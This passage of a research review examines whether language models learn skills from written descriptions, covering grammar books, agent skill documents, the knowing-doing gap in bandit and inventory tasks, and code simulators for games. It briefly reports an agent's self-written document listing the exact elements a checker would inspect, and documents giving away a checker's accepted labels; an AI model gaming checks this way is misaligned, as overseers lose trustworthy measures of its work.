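| No Kalamang material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples. Most of that advantage disappeared when the examples included glosses, which label the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. The model scored 33.7 with the glossed examples, and the remaining 0.7-point gap was not statistically significant. But glosses also describe grammar, so grammar may have helped the model mainly when it was attached to a particular sentence.

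The explanations alone doubled the score in both directions, but a word list about a ninth as long did better. A selection of example sentences less than 1% of the book's length scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, more than the whole book. In Nepali and Guarani, too, the translated examples did better than the full grammar books, by up to 4 points.

Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks that test grammar directly, including picking the genuine Kalamang sentence over a scrambled version. On this task, a compact list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word-order rules, beat the example sentences by up to 3 percentage points and the whole book by up to 8. So the model could use stated grammar when the task called for it and someone had condensed it. The grammar book was written for linguists, not for people trying to learn Kalamang, which probably made its explanations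 harder to apply.

The study tested two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Both are weak by current standards, and a stronger model might get more from the explanations. The CL-bench results make it unlikely that 2025 models had solved the problem, but they don't show how well a current model would learn Kalamang.

### Skill documents for professional work

Developers now write manuals, called skill documents, for AI agents. Each is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The agent first sees only the name and a one-line description, and opens the rest if it seems relevant. By spring 2026 people had published about two million skill documents.

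*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much skill documents help models with 87 professional tasks in eight domains. The researchers estimated that most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. Each combination attempted each task three times with expert-written skill documents and three times without, starting from a fresh environment each time, and a program checked each result. The documents had to contain expertise for a class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to the test case.

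The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The best, GPT-5.5 in a harness called OpenHands, went from 51.5% to 67.3%, so even with expert instructions it failed about a third of the time. Gains varied widely between domains:

| Domain | Gain in points | Without documents | With documents | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
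| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that documents help less in areas models have already read a lot about, such as programming and mathematics. But natural science and mathematics started from similar pass rates and ended far apart, so a low starting score is not what makes a document useful. With only 5 to 16 tasks per domain, a few unusual tasks can also shift the averages a lot.

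One task shows more clearly what the documents supplied. The agent had to identify stations at risk of flooding from US river data. Without a document, agents improvised, for example by picking a simple threshold, and passed 1.9% of the time. The document named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, and gave the function calls for fitting it. With the document, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models had very likely read about this distribution in training and could certainly call a Python function, but they had not connected either with the task on their own.

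Other documents were more like ordinary software documentation. A guide to the relevant library raised agents' pass rate on creating an Excel pivot table with code from 1.9% to 40.7%. No model had completed a task involving hedge funds' regulatory filings, but the pass rate rose to 68.5% with a document explaining how to query the regulator's database and how the filings are laid out.

Gains were larger with short documents than with long ones. Tasks gained 19.0 points with compact documents, 21.5 with standard-length ones, 14.5 with detailed ones and 0.7 with the longest, though the last figure is uncertain because it comes from only five tasks. Tasks with one to three documents also gained more (18 to 19 points) than tasks with four or more (10.1 points).

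The overall gain of 16.6 points can't be assumed to hold for documents in general, because reviewers rejected tasks on which documents made no measurable difference, and the documents came from the top quarter of those available, by the researchers' own quality score. The agents could also run code and read the errors, and some documents included scripts for them to run. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, the documents commonly supplied a ready-made script and the exact file format that the checking program expected. The experiment did not test agents with irrelevant text of the same length.

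#### When a good document doesn't help

Agents did worse with the documents on 13 of the 87 tasks. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran the tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. The documents raised the overall pass rate in all nine combinations of model and harness, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 37% of the tasks they helped some combinations and hurt others. Each combination made only three attempts per task in each condition, so some of these reversals must be due to chance.

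Others have a visible cause. The documents for an exam-scheduling task recommended integer programming, a demanding but exact optimisation method. Without the documents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Codex harness passed all three times, at least once with a simpler search method. With them, it timed out all three times, and in one of these runs it made a mistake in the formulation and then got stuck debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three times with the same documents, and in one run it switched to a simpler method when its solver failed.

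Instructions can fail by assuming knowledge the reader lacks, as when a beginner's recipe starts with "make a roux". Cheng and colleagues found another example among published documents. For a task about standardising laboratory results, the document ranked most relevant was a medical unit converter. Using it required knowing which units the data were in, and working that out was part of the task. A document that covered the missing steps ranked second. Across 23 tasks, the pass rate of the weakest of three combinations, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, was 17.39% with no document and 14.49% with the top-ranked one.

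Agents in ordinary use often have to find the right document themselves. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the gains from skill documents shrank as conditions became more realistic and nearly vanished in the hardest setting. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 skill documents for software engineering and classed 92 as ineffective. The average pass rate rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%, because the agents could already do most of the work without the documents. Four documents clearly helped by supplying procedures that the agent would otherwise have left out.

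### Documents that agents write for themselves

If a model already knows a procedure from its training, writing it down first might help the model use it. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their combinations. One session of the agent looked at the task and wrote skill documents without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those documents. Pass rates were lower than with no documents, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-written documents had raised pass rates for the same three combinations by 18 to 25 points.

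The researchers then read a small number of runs, chosen for their extreme results. Many agents had never opened the documents. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, 10 of 12 audited runs contained no sign of them. With Claude, the session for writing the document and the session for solving the task shared one trial, and the writing sometimes used up the time for the task. In one case, Claude had already produced a correct file during the writing session but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task.

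Some agents did read the documents and repeated an error in them. In a task about a scanned 3D part, the agent's own document said that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Later runs used the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The experts' document warned against assuming millimetres. The researchers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the data may have been ambiguous, but the agent's document had presented a guess as a rule. In the clearest success, the agent's document listed the exact page elements that the checker would inspect, so it gave away the answers.

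The audit doesn't fully explain the fall, because an unopened document can't make an agent do worse than having no document. Something else must have lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The few missing runs would account for only about one point of GPT-5.5's fall and three of Gemini's, even if all of them had succeeded. It is safer to conclude that self-written documents failed to help than that they do harm.

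A later study of financial tasks supports this reading. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) had agents write one to three documents and reload them within the same attempt. The agents opened the documents in nearly every case, but their average score rose by only 0.5 points out of 100, which may be no real gain, while the amount of text they processed about doubled. In a smaller follow-up with four models, the researchers stopped cutting long documents short. Self-written documents raised scores by 3.9 points in that test, but agents scored 6.6 points higher with human-written documents than with self-written ones.

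Models write better skill documents when they work from good source material. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), documents a model generated from CL-bench's material raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%. Those documents reorganised expertise that was already in the prompt, whereas the SkillsBench agents had to supply it from memory. Models can also improve their own documents by diagnosing and rewriting them, which closed 47% to 67% of the gap to human-written documents in *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026).

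### What the words add without the code

Most studies of skill documents test the instructions and the scripts together, but Bek and colleagues also tested them separately. They gave eight models written documents, ready-made financial tools, both or neither. The tasks included building portfolios, stress-testing them and analysing company accounts. With neither, the average score was 36.6 out of 100. Documents alone raised it to 42.2 and tools alone to 56.1. Both together gave 52.8, less than the tools alone, partly because the agents had only 12 turns and used some of them to read the documents. The agents also accessed the tools differently when they had both, so reading may not account for the whole difference.

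On stress tests, which require exact calculation, the score rose from 1.7 to 8.6 with documents and to 46.9 with tools. The documents described the calculation, but the agent still did not carry it out accurately. An agent that calls a ready-made function has not learned to do the calculation itself, because the programmer who wrote the function did that part.

Documents had their largest effect on identifying a portfolio's risks, where they raised the score from 2.3 to 38.2, while tools raised it only to 2.9. Much of this gain came from the document listing, word for word, the only four risk labels the checker accepted. When the researchers corrected this and other scoring flaws, the gain on this task for six of the models, given documents and tools together, fell from 37.6 points to 7.9. An agent needs to know its employer's labels, but learning them doesn't teach it to analyse risk.

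A description in the prompt therefore seems to contribute mostly choices and conventions, such as which method to use, the order of the steps, what local terms mean and what form the result must take. A model that can already perform the steps may need nothing more, as with the flood data, and the improvement can be very large. Where the model can't perform a step reliably, examples or working code help more than further explanation. This division is approximate, because written rules alone let models solve some CL-bench tasks they could not otherwise have solved, and better models may be able to build longer procedures from steps they can already perform.

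A model that can perform every step of a task can still fail if it misreads the description. Bek and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, manage a portfolio in nine stages according to a client's written mandate. All 33 portfolios complied with the mandate when the researchers supplied correct inputs at every stage, but none did when the model worked from its own earlier outputs. At the first stage, the model had recorded the mandate in a form that the later software didn't recognise, and several of the client's limits were lost. Its later compliance checks used this faulty version and passed the portfolio every time.

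## Why models state the right move and then fail to make it

GPT-4.1's portfolios broke their mandate because the model recorded the client's limits wrongly at the start. A model can also record everything correctly and still act wrongly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it called instead of raising in the poker hand. This failure is called the knowing-doing gap. Games and simple algorithms are convenient for measuring it because a program can compute the correct move and compare it with both the model's reasoning and its action.

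### Calculating the best button and pressing another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models from 2024, on a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. The models had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In this problem, the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own hidden average, so the model has to use some presses to find out which buttons have high averages and the rest to collect rewards from the best one it has found.

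The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a well-known solution. For each button a, it computes

UCB(a) = m(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a)),

where m(a) is the button's average reward so far, n(a) is how often the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The player then presses the button with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses. It is infinite for a button with none, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any. Under this rule, as *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) sets out, the total reward lost by not always pressing the best button grows only with the logarithm of the number of presses.

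In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 2 27B had pressed blue four times, for an average of 0.49, and green seven times, for an average of 0.79. With t = 11, the values are:

- blue: 0.49 + √(2 ln 11 / 4) = 0.49 + 1.09 = 1.58;
- green: 0.79 + √(2 ln 11 / 7) = 0.79 + 0.83 = 1.62;
- every other button: infinite.

Gemma wrote out the formula and got 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for the buttons it hadn't pressed. It should therefore have pressed a new button next. Instead, it wrote "We'll explore these later" about the new buttons, wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green.

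The researchers scored knowing and doing separately over 64 games. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. They called a press optimal if it went to the button with the highest true value, and greedy if it went to the best of the buttons already tried. Gemma's calculations were correct 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation it made the greedy press 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21%. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

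These definitions make the failure narrower than it first appears. Once a player has tried every button, the best button tried so far is also the best overall, so every greedy error was a failure to try a new button. A model that ignores one button for a whole game adds an error with every later press, so a single bad habit can produce dozens of errors. While a button remains untried, a correct calculation takes little more than noticing it, so the 87% may be weak evidence of how well Gemma could use the formula once every value was finite.

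Other results from the same study support this reading. Without instructions to use UCB, the 27B model tried only about 65% of the buttons in ten-button games, and no model size tried more than about a quarter when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. But the 27B model chose well once it had results from every button. When the researchers made it try each one once at the start, it came close to matching UCB.

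Schmied and colleagues tested no frontier model, and a later repeat used a smaller model of about the same age. *PaperGuide* (2026) gave a three-button version to Qwen2.5-7B, which identified the best button in 13.7% of steps and then pressed it 41.6% of the time. After the model was trained as an agent for reading research papers, those rates were 16.5% and 50.3%. Random guessing would identify the best button a third of the time, so the low identification rates probably include steps where the model never finished its calculations. Most of this model's failures came before it had identified the best button.

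### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the 2B and 9B models on their own written reasoning and button presses. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward than before. The share of buttons the 2B model tried also rose by 12 percentage points, although it had dropped over the first 10,000 updates.

Training also weakened the 2B model's tendency to press whichever button appeared most often in its record, even if that button gave low rewards. When the record contained up to ten repeats of one button, the model's share of presses on the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but with many more repeats the tendency largely remained. Adding a point of reward for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, so the ordinary reward had not encouraged enough exploration.

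The method also worked on noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The average reached only 0.45 when the prompt no longer listed the legal moves, so part of the model's earlier success depended on not having to work them out itself.

The paper concludes that RL narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but its evidence for this is indirect. The researchers measured the gap in the 27B model, but the main bandit results after training cover only the 2B and 9B models. They tried training the 27B model through a compact LoRA adapter and found that this wasn't enough to improve its decisions. They don't report repeating the UCB calculation test on any trained model. The trained models played better, but this could come from better habits as easily as from closer attention to a calculation.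 The 2B model learned to play about as well as UCB by imitating 32,000 games of a UCB player, whether or not the examples included the calculations, so it could acquire the behaviour without ever stating the rule.

### What game manuals have added

People often learn a game by reading its manual and then playing. Two systems older than today's language-model agents also combined reading with playing, and their results show how much a manual can add to practice.

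Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, built a program to play Civilization II, a strategy game about founding cities and raising armies. Before each move, the program played 500 short simulated games from the current position and used the scores to adjust a small neural network. The network also received the official manual, and learned which sentence applied to the position and which of its words described a situation or an action. For example, advice to build cities on grassland beside a river could raise the estimated value of building there. The program started with 135 words that matched labels in the game, such as terrain names, and used the scores to learn the other connections between words and the game.

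The researchers compared four versions over 200 games each, counting wins against the game's built-in opponent within 100 steps:

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| Simple model, no text | 17.3% |
| Neural network, no text | 26.1% |
| Neural network with the manual's words scrambled | 40.3% |
| Neural network with the real manual | 53.7% |

The real manual gave a 27.6-point advantage over the best version without text. A scrambled manual, which contains no usable advice, accounted for 14.2 of those points, probably because the network that processed it was larger. The meaning of the text therefore added about 13.4 points. In full-length games, the version with the manual won 65.4% and the best version without text won 31.5%. That comparison didn't include a scrambled manual, so it overstates the advice's contribution by an unknown amount.

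The manual was written for beginners and helped mainly at the start. A version that used it for the first 50 steps and then ignored it won 53.3% of games, about as many as the version that used it throughout.

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used manuals for Atari games to create extra feedback for an ordinary RL agent, which never received any text. One language model extracted answers to questions such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. Another then answered yes or no to whether the player should hit a ghost to win. Whenever the player's character touched a ghost, the program gave the agent 5 points if the answer was yes and took 5 away if it was no.

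The researchers altered three games so that players learned their score only at the end. With the manual, the score of Agent57, a strong RL agent from 2020, rose from −23 to 0 in Tennis, from 708 to 1,000 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2 to 38 in Breakout. In the normal versions, which award points during play, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final score, so it seems to have helped by replacing missing feedback. The researchers also supplied the positions of objects in the three altered games and did not compare the manual with arbitrary rewards for touching objects, so the gains can't be credited entirely to the manual's content.

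Neither study tested a player that had the manual but did not learn from play, so neither measured the effect of reading alone. The only clean estimate of the text's contribution is the 13.4 points in Civilization II, where the player also ran hundreds of simulated games per move.

### Possible causes of the gap

Today's language models can read a rule and try to follow it without any such training, so their failures need another explanation. *Comprehension Without Competence* attributes these failures to the way models are built, arguing that explaining a procedure and executing it use separate internal pathways. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o correctly described how to compare decimals, but both said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. On this account, a model's representation of "9.11" blends all its uses, including software versions, and its layers approximate arithmetic from patterns instead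 of computing it. If so, larger models would have the same problem.

The decimals example also counts against the strongest version of this claim. While explaining the procedure, Sonnet 4 worked through the same comparison and correctly concluded that 9.90 was larger, so the written procedure did guide the calculation when both were in the same answer. The paper analyzes only models without tools or extended reasoning, and both of these models are now old.

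Measurements inside a model can show that information is present, but not that the model has drawn a conclusion from it. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier trained on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B ranked hazardous medical cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, while the model's own answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports a gap of 53 points, but the two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other means little. The classifier had also learned what counts as a hazard from labelled cases, so its score doesn't show that the model had reached the same conclusions.

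Habits from training may also override the rule. The 2B Gemma model's tendency to copy the most frequent button is one such habit, and Gemma 27B's preference for options that have already given a reward may be another. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the meanings of options' names bias which options a model explores, even though the names are unrelated to the rewards. The tests included Gemini models as well as smaller open ones, so irrelevant associations also influence models other than Gemma 2.

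*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes what may be a similar habit. Qwen models often recognised from a source's record that it was lying when it reported the opposite of every result. But when a separate prompt asked which option paid, they followed the source's report more than 80% of the time, even on the same records where they had recognised the lie. They may habitually take reports at face value, but the second prompt didn't include their earlier verdict, so they would have had to work it out again. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between recognising and acting than a case where a model contradicts a conclusion already in its context.

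A model may also lose track of the current situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that play board-game moves suited to positions in their training data but wrong for the current board, and then justify them fluently. Losing track would also help explain why the models Panda and colleagues tested became less accurate as their lists of arithmetic steps grew longer. It can't explain why Gemma pressed the green button, because the model had written only a few lines earlier that the other buttons had infinite value.

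### Correct diagnosis, costly order

Models that fail mainly because they lose track of the situation should state wrong beliefs about it. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested this by having four models manage the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, including port congestion, a supplier's health and the level of demand, changed at random. Each model saw only imperfect signs of them, such as how long ships were waiting for a berth. Every week it placed an order and had to write down what it thought was happening. Shipping a unit by sea normally cost $4 and took three weeks, air freight cost $15 and arrived the next week, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

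The researchers compared the models with two programs. A simple one ordered up to a fixed stock level and ignored all the signs. The other, a Bayesian program, saw exactly what the model saw, updated the probability of each hidden condition, and tried out possible orders in about 200 simulated futures. The model's skill was

skill = (C_simple − C_model) / (C_simple − C_Bayes),

where each C is a total cost. In one scenario the simple program spent $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26. The results for all 50 scenarios, from July 2026, were:

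| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Scenarios where it beat the simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 |

The models noticed problems about equally often, usually in the week the problems began, but they spent very different amounts. A few very expensive runs pull down DeepSeek's average, and its median skill was slightly positive, at 0.15. Even so, failure to notice problems can't explain why two models did so much worse than the others.

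The paper also reports that, in scenarios with long disruptions, models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. This rate is a poor measure of failure to act, as Deb and Krishnan acknowledge. Severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause a shortage, and a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier. All four models ran out more often in weeks when they had named the problem than in weeks when they had missed it.

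In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port but still counted the 104 units delayed in transit as adequate supply. It ordered nothing, even after two weeks with no stock. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure. But it locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already on the way.

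Neither model worked out the right order and then placed a different one. Sonnet argued for ordering nothing and ordered nothing. Its mistake came between the diagnosis and the plan, so STOCKTAKE measures a wider failure than the one in Gemma's bandit games. The models may also have fallen short partly because they had only a description in words, while the Bayesian program knew the true probabilities of each disruption.

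### How reasoning steers the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simpler decisions in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* and also looked inside the model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the model didn't have to remember anything. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and the question may have prompted a check that the model had skipped when choosing its move.

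The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from its activations and its preferences from its past moves. They defined the belief–action gap as

R = max over a′ of E[g(s after a′)] − E[g(s after a)],

where a is the move the model made, a′ is any possible move, s is the resulting state, g is the estimated value of that state to the model, and E averages over the model's estimated beliefs about where it is. R is zero if the model makes the best move by its own estimated beliefs and preferences. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Yet the model's position became harder to read from its activations, with the exact square recoverable 13.1% of the time after reasoning compared with 34.8% before. Reasoning seems to have improved the choice of move without giving the model a sharper picture of the grid.

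These estimates are rough. With four possible moves, the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. More direct evidence came from interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing a choice. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the model's answers about the grid switching between right and wrong, so most changes did not come from correcting a mistaken belief.

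Changing the model's written reasoning affected its choice of move much more than directly editing its activations did. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move from that decision an average probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move 13% to 17%. In another test, they added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. One method of editing the activations did no better than a random edit.

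This is hard to reconcile with fully separate pathways for explaining and executing, since text about what to do clearly influences what the model does. It also suggests where Gemma went wrong. Gemma listed the values correctly, then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. Its action followed its written conclusion, so the error came in drawing that conclusion from the list. Haiku's poker hand looks similar, because Haiku gave a reason for calling that wasn't part of the rule. In both cases, a habitual preference could have entered when the model summed up its calculation. Two examples can't establish this, but they fit a habit better than a lost position or a disconnected pathway.

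### Reasoning models and running code

If the weak point is the step from calculation to conclusion, models trained to reason at length should do better, and on some tasks they do. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool and then call it. It subtracted the share of cases where the model judged wrongly but acted correctly from the share where it judged correctly but acted wrongly. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. A difference near zero could hide equal numbers of both errors, but the reasoning version clearly failed to act on its own judgment less often than the ordinary one.

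*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) found a smaller improvement on economics problems about two competing cafés. On three of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model from 2025, identified the right principle in 29.6% of its answers but never applied it successfully. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from the same year, identified the principle in 37.0% of its answers and applied it correctly in 18.5%.

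When Singh told GPT-5-mini to state the principles, then make predictions, then decide, both figures were 25.9%. Singh says this fully closed the gap, but they matched partly because the model identified the right principle less often, and Singh still counts a gap in 14.8% of individual answers. Each percentage is based on only 27 answers.

Newer models still have this gap in medicine, but it appears small. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. They mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their final decision in 3.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 9.1% (Qwen 3.6-Plus) of cases. Often the model listed the correct treatment among several acceptable ones and then asked for more information. That may be excessive caution, and a model that mentions a treatment doesn't necessarily know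 it is the right one. Gemini's rate is low partly because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

A model can avoid many execution errors by writing its algorithm as code and running it. A short program for the bandit task would count the presses, compute the UCB values and select the highest, so the model could not favour green. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends this approach both for the knowing-doing gap and for losing track of a board. *Comprehension Without Competence* also accepts it as a workaround, and cites experiments in which models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles better by writing a program than by listing the moves. Agents in 2026 routinely run code, so a model's failure to carry out an algorithm in prose is weak evidence of what it can do with a computer.

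Code helps less when the model has misunderstood the problem. If Claude Sonnet 5 had written a stock-control program that counted the delayed units as available, the program would have repeated the mistake every week. To catch the error, the model would have needed to test its plan against what was likely to happen next at the port, as the Bayesian program did with its simulated futures.

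## Rehearsing in a simulation instead of the real world

The Bayesian program in STOCKTAKE could test its orders in simulated futures because its designers had given it the true probability of each disruption. If a language model could build such a simulation from what it had read, it could practise a skill without attempting the real task. Researchers call a program or network that predicts the results of actions a world model.

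An agent can rehearse by imagining outcomes in words, by writing a simulator as code and running it, or by training inside a neural network that has learned how an environment behaves. The agent can write the code almost entirely from a rulebook, but the neural network usually learns from records of someone doing the task.

### From a rulebook to a program

Games are a convenient test because their rules are short and a referee program can check every move. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators for ten games, four of them invented or adapted for the study. The researchers first recorded the positions, legal moves and rewards from five complete games played by an agent that moved at random. Gemini received these records with the written rules, then wrote Python functions that list the legal moves in a position,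 work out the position after a move, and calculate the players' rewards.

Each recorded move became an automatic test of the code. In noughts and crosses, for example, a test sets up a recorded board, applies the recorded move and checks that the program produces the next board. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and tried again, up to a limit of 500 attempts. Noughts and crosses took two calls to the model on average, a new chess variant about five, and backgammon about 17. On fresh games, the programs for the five games without hidden information predicted at least 99.9% of moves correctly.

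The finished program contains the rules but no strategy, so Monte Carlo tree search chooses moves by playing out possible continuations inside the program. It repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, using the UCB rule from the coloured-button games to divide its attempts between moves that have done well and moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it finishes the game several times with random moves and credits the result to every move on the path. After 1,000 rounds, it plays the move that looks best. Card games need one more function, which generates possible hidden cards based on what the player has seen.

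The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, choosing its moves directly with the same rules and the same five recorded games. These are the results for the games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 100 games in each seat:

| Game | Wins going first | Wins going second | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 100 | 100 | 3 of 200 |
| Backgammon | 100 | 100 | 200 of 200 |
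| Noughts and crosses | 5 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger noughts and crosses (new) | 89 | 93 | 0 of 182 |
| Chess variant (new) | 100 | 100 | 189 of 200 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 91 | 75 | 16 of 166 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 35 | 33 | 16 of 68 |

A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to move in time, and the arena did not list the legal moves. The backgammon and chess results therefore mainly show that Gemini could not follow the rules when it played directly, although it could write them as code. Connect Four and the larger noughts and crosses are better evidence that its opponent played better, because Gemini rarely forfeited there and still lost.

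A tougher opponent ran the same kind of search on each game's actual code. The simulator-based player roughly matched it at the chess variant, with 67 wins and 60 losses, but won only 15 of 200 games of backgammon. The paper describes the two players as similarly good in every game, which the backgammon result contradicts, and doesn't explain the losses.

Games with hidden information were harder. In Hand of War, the simulator-based player lost 118 games to Gemini, 50 of them by forfeit, and lost more often than it won against random moves. In gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages, Gemini used all 500 attempts at the code, which still failed about a fifth of its tests. The player using that code beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game. The player forfeited 94% of its own games against the search with the true code.

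Tree search allows rehearsal before each move but leaves no lasting skill. Lehrach and colleagues also trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning (RL) for 10 million steps inside the simulators, against an opponent that moved at random. In the chess variant, the trained network went second against Gemini and won 95 of 100 games, only five of them by forfeit. In Connect Four, it won 92 games going first and lost 98 going second. A random opponent rarely exploits a weak defence, so the network may never have had to learn to defend well.

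#### What the rules and the recorded games each supplied

Gemini always had both the rules and the recorded games, so these results can't separate their effects. Aguilar Martín (2026) withheld the rules in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. Without them, models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family failed in all five attempts to write a correct simulator for the same chess variant, and in all five for Trike, an obscure board game. They succeeded in two of five attempts at the larger noughts and crosses, apparently because they recognised the game. With the rules restored, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in four of five attempts at the chess variant and four of five at Trike.

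The written rules therefore supplied most of the content, and the recordings served mainly to catch mistakes. Some of that checking may be possible without playing the game. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write about five short test scenarios per game from the rules. They combined these with general checks, such as that a finished game offers no further moves, and used the results as rewards to train a model with 3 billion parameters. The model, which had also trained on correct programs for a set of games, got better at writing valid simulators. Hidden information remained difficult. Scenarios written from the rules also can't reveal a rule that the description leaves out.

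### Passing every test and still losing

Aguilar Martín studied this kind of omission by adding a rule to the chess variant. If neither side has captured the other's general after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games, which usually end sooner, but about half of the games between competent programs.

The experiment left the rule out of the description given to GPT-5.4-mini and tested the resulting code on about 40 random games. The chance that the rule decides none of 40 such games is 0.975^40, or about 36%. In those cases, the test does not reveal that the simulator is missing the rule.

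Nine of 20 incomplete simulators passed with perfect scores. A player using one of them to search scored 34.5% against a player with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win, while two players with the true rules scored about 50% against each other. Simulators written from the complete rules scored 47.1%. In a larger comparison, leaving only this rule out of a hand-written program lowered the score from 49.5% to 40.4%. The incomplete program agreed with the real game on more than 98% of the positions its search visited, but its errors were concentrated in the few positions that decided games.

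Testing on 200 random games would catch this rule more than 99% of the time. But a rule that decides one random game in a thousand would go undetected about 82% of the time. The models translated the rules they had into code but did not infer the missing one. Showing them more examples of it did not help, even when Aguilar Martín chose the examples to reveal the rule.

Aguilar Martín had to construct this case. Among six other rules tested in two games, those that strongly affected skilled play also came up often in random play. When the descriptions were complete, no simulator that passed its tests went substantially wrong in the positions the search explored. So a full rulebook for a small game may be a safe basis for rehearsal. But descriptions of most real skills leave out far more than one tiebreak, and the omissions are likely to matter most in situations that beginners rarely reach.

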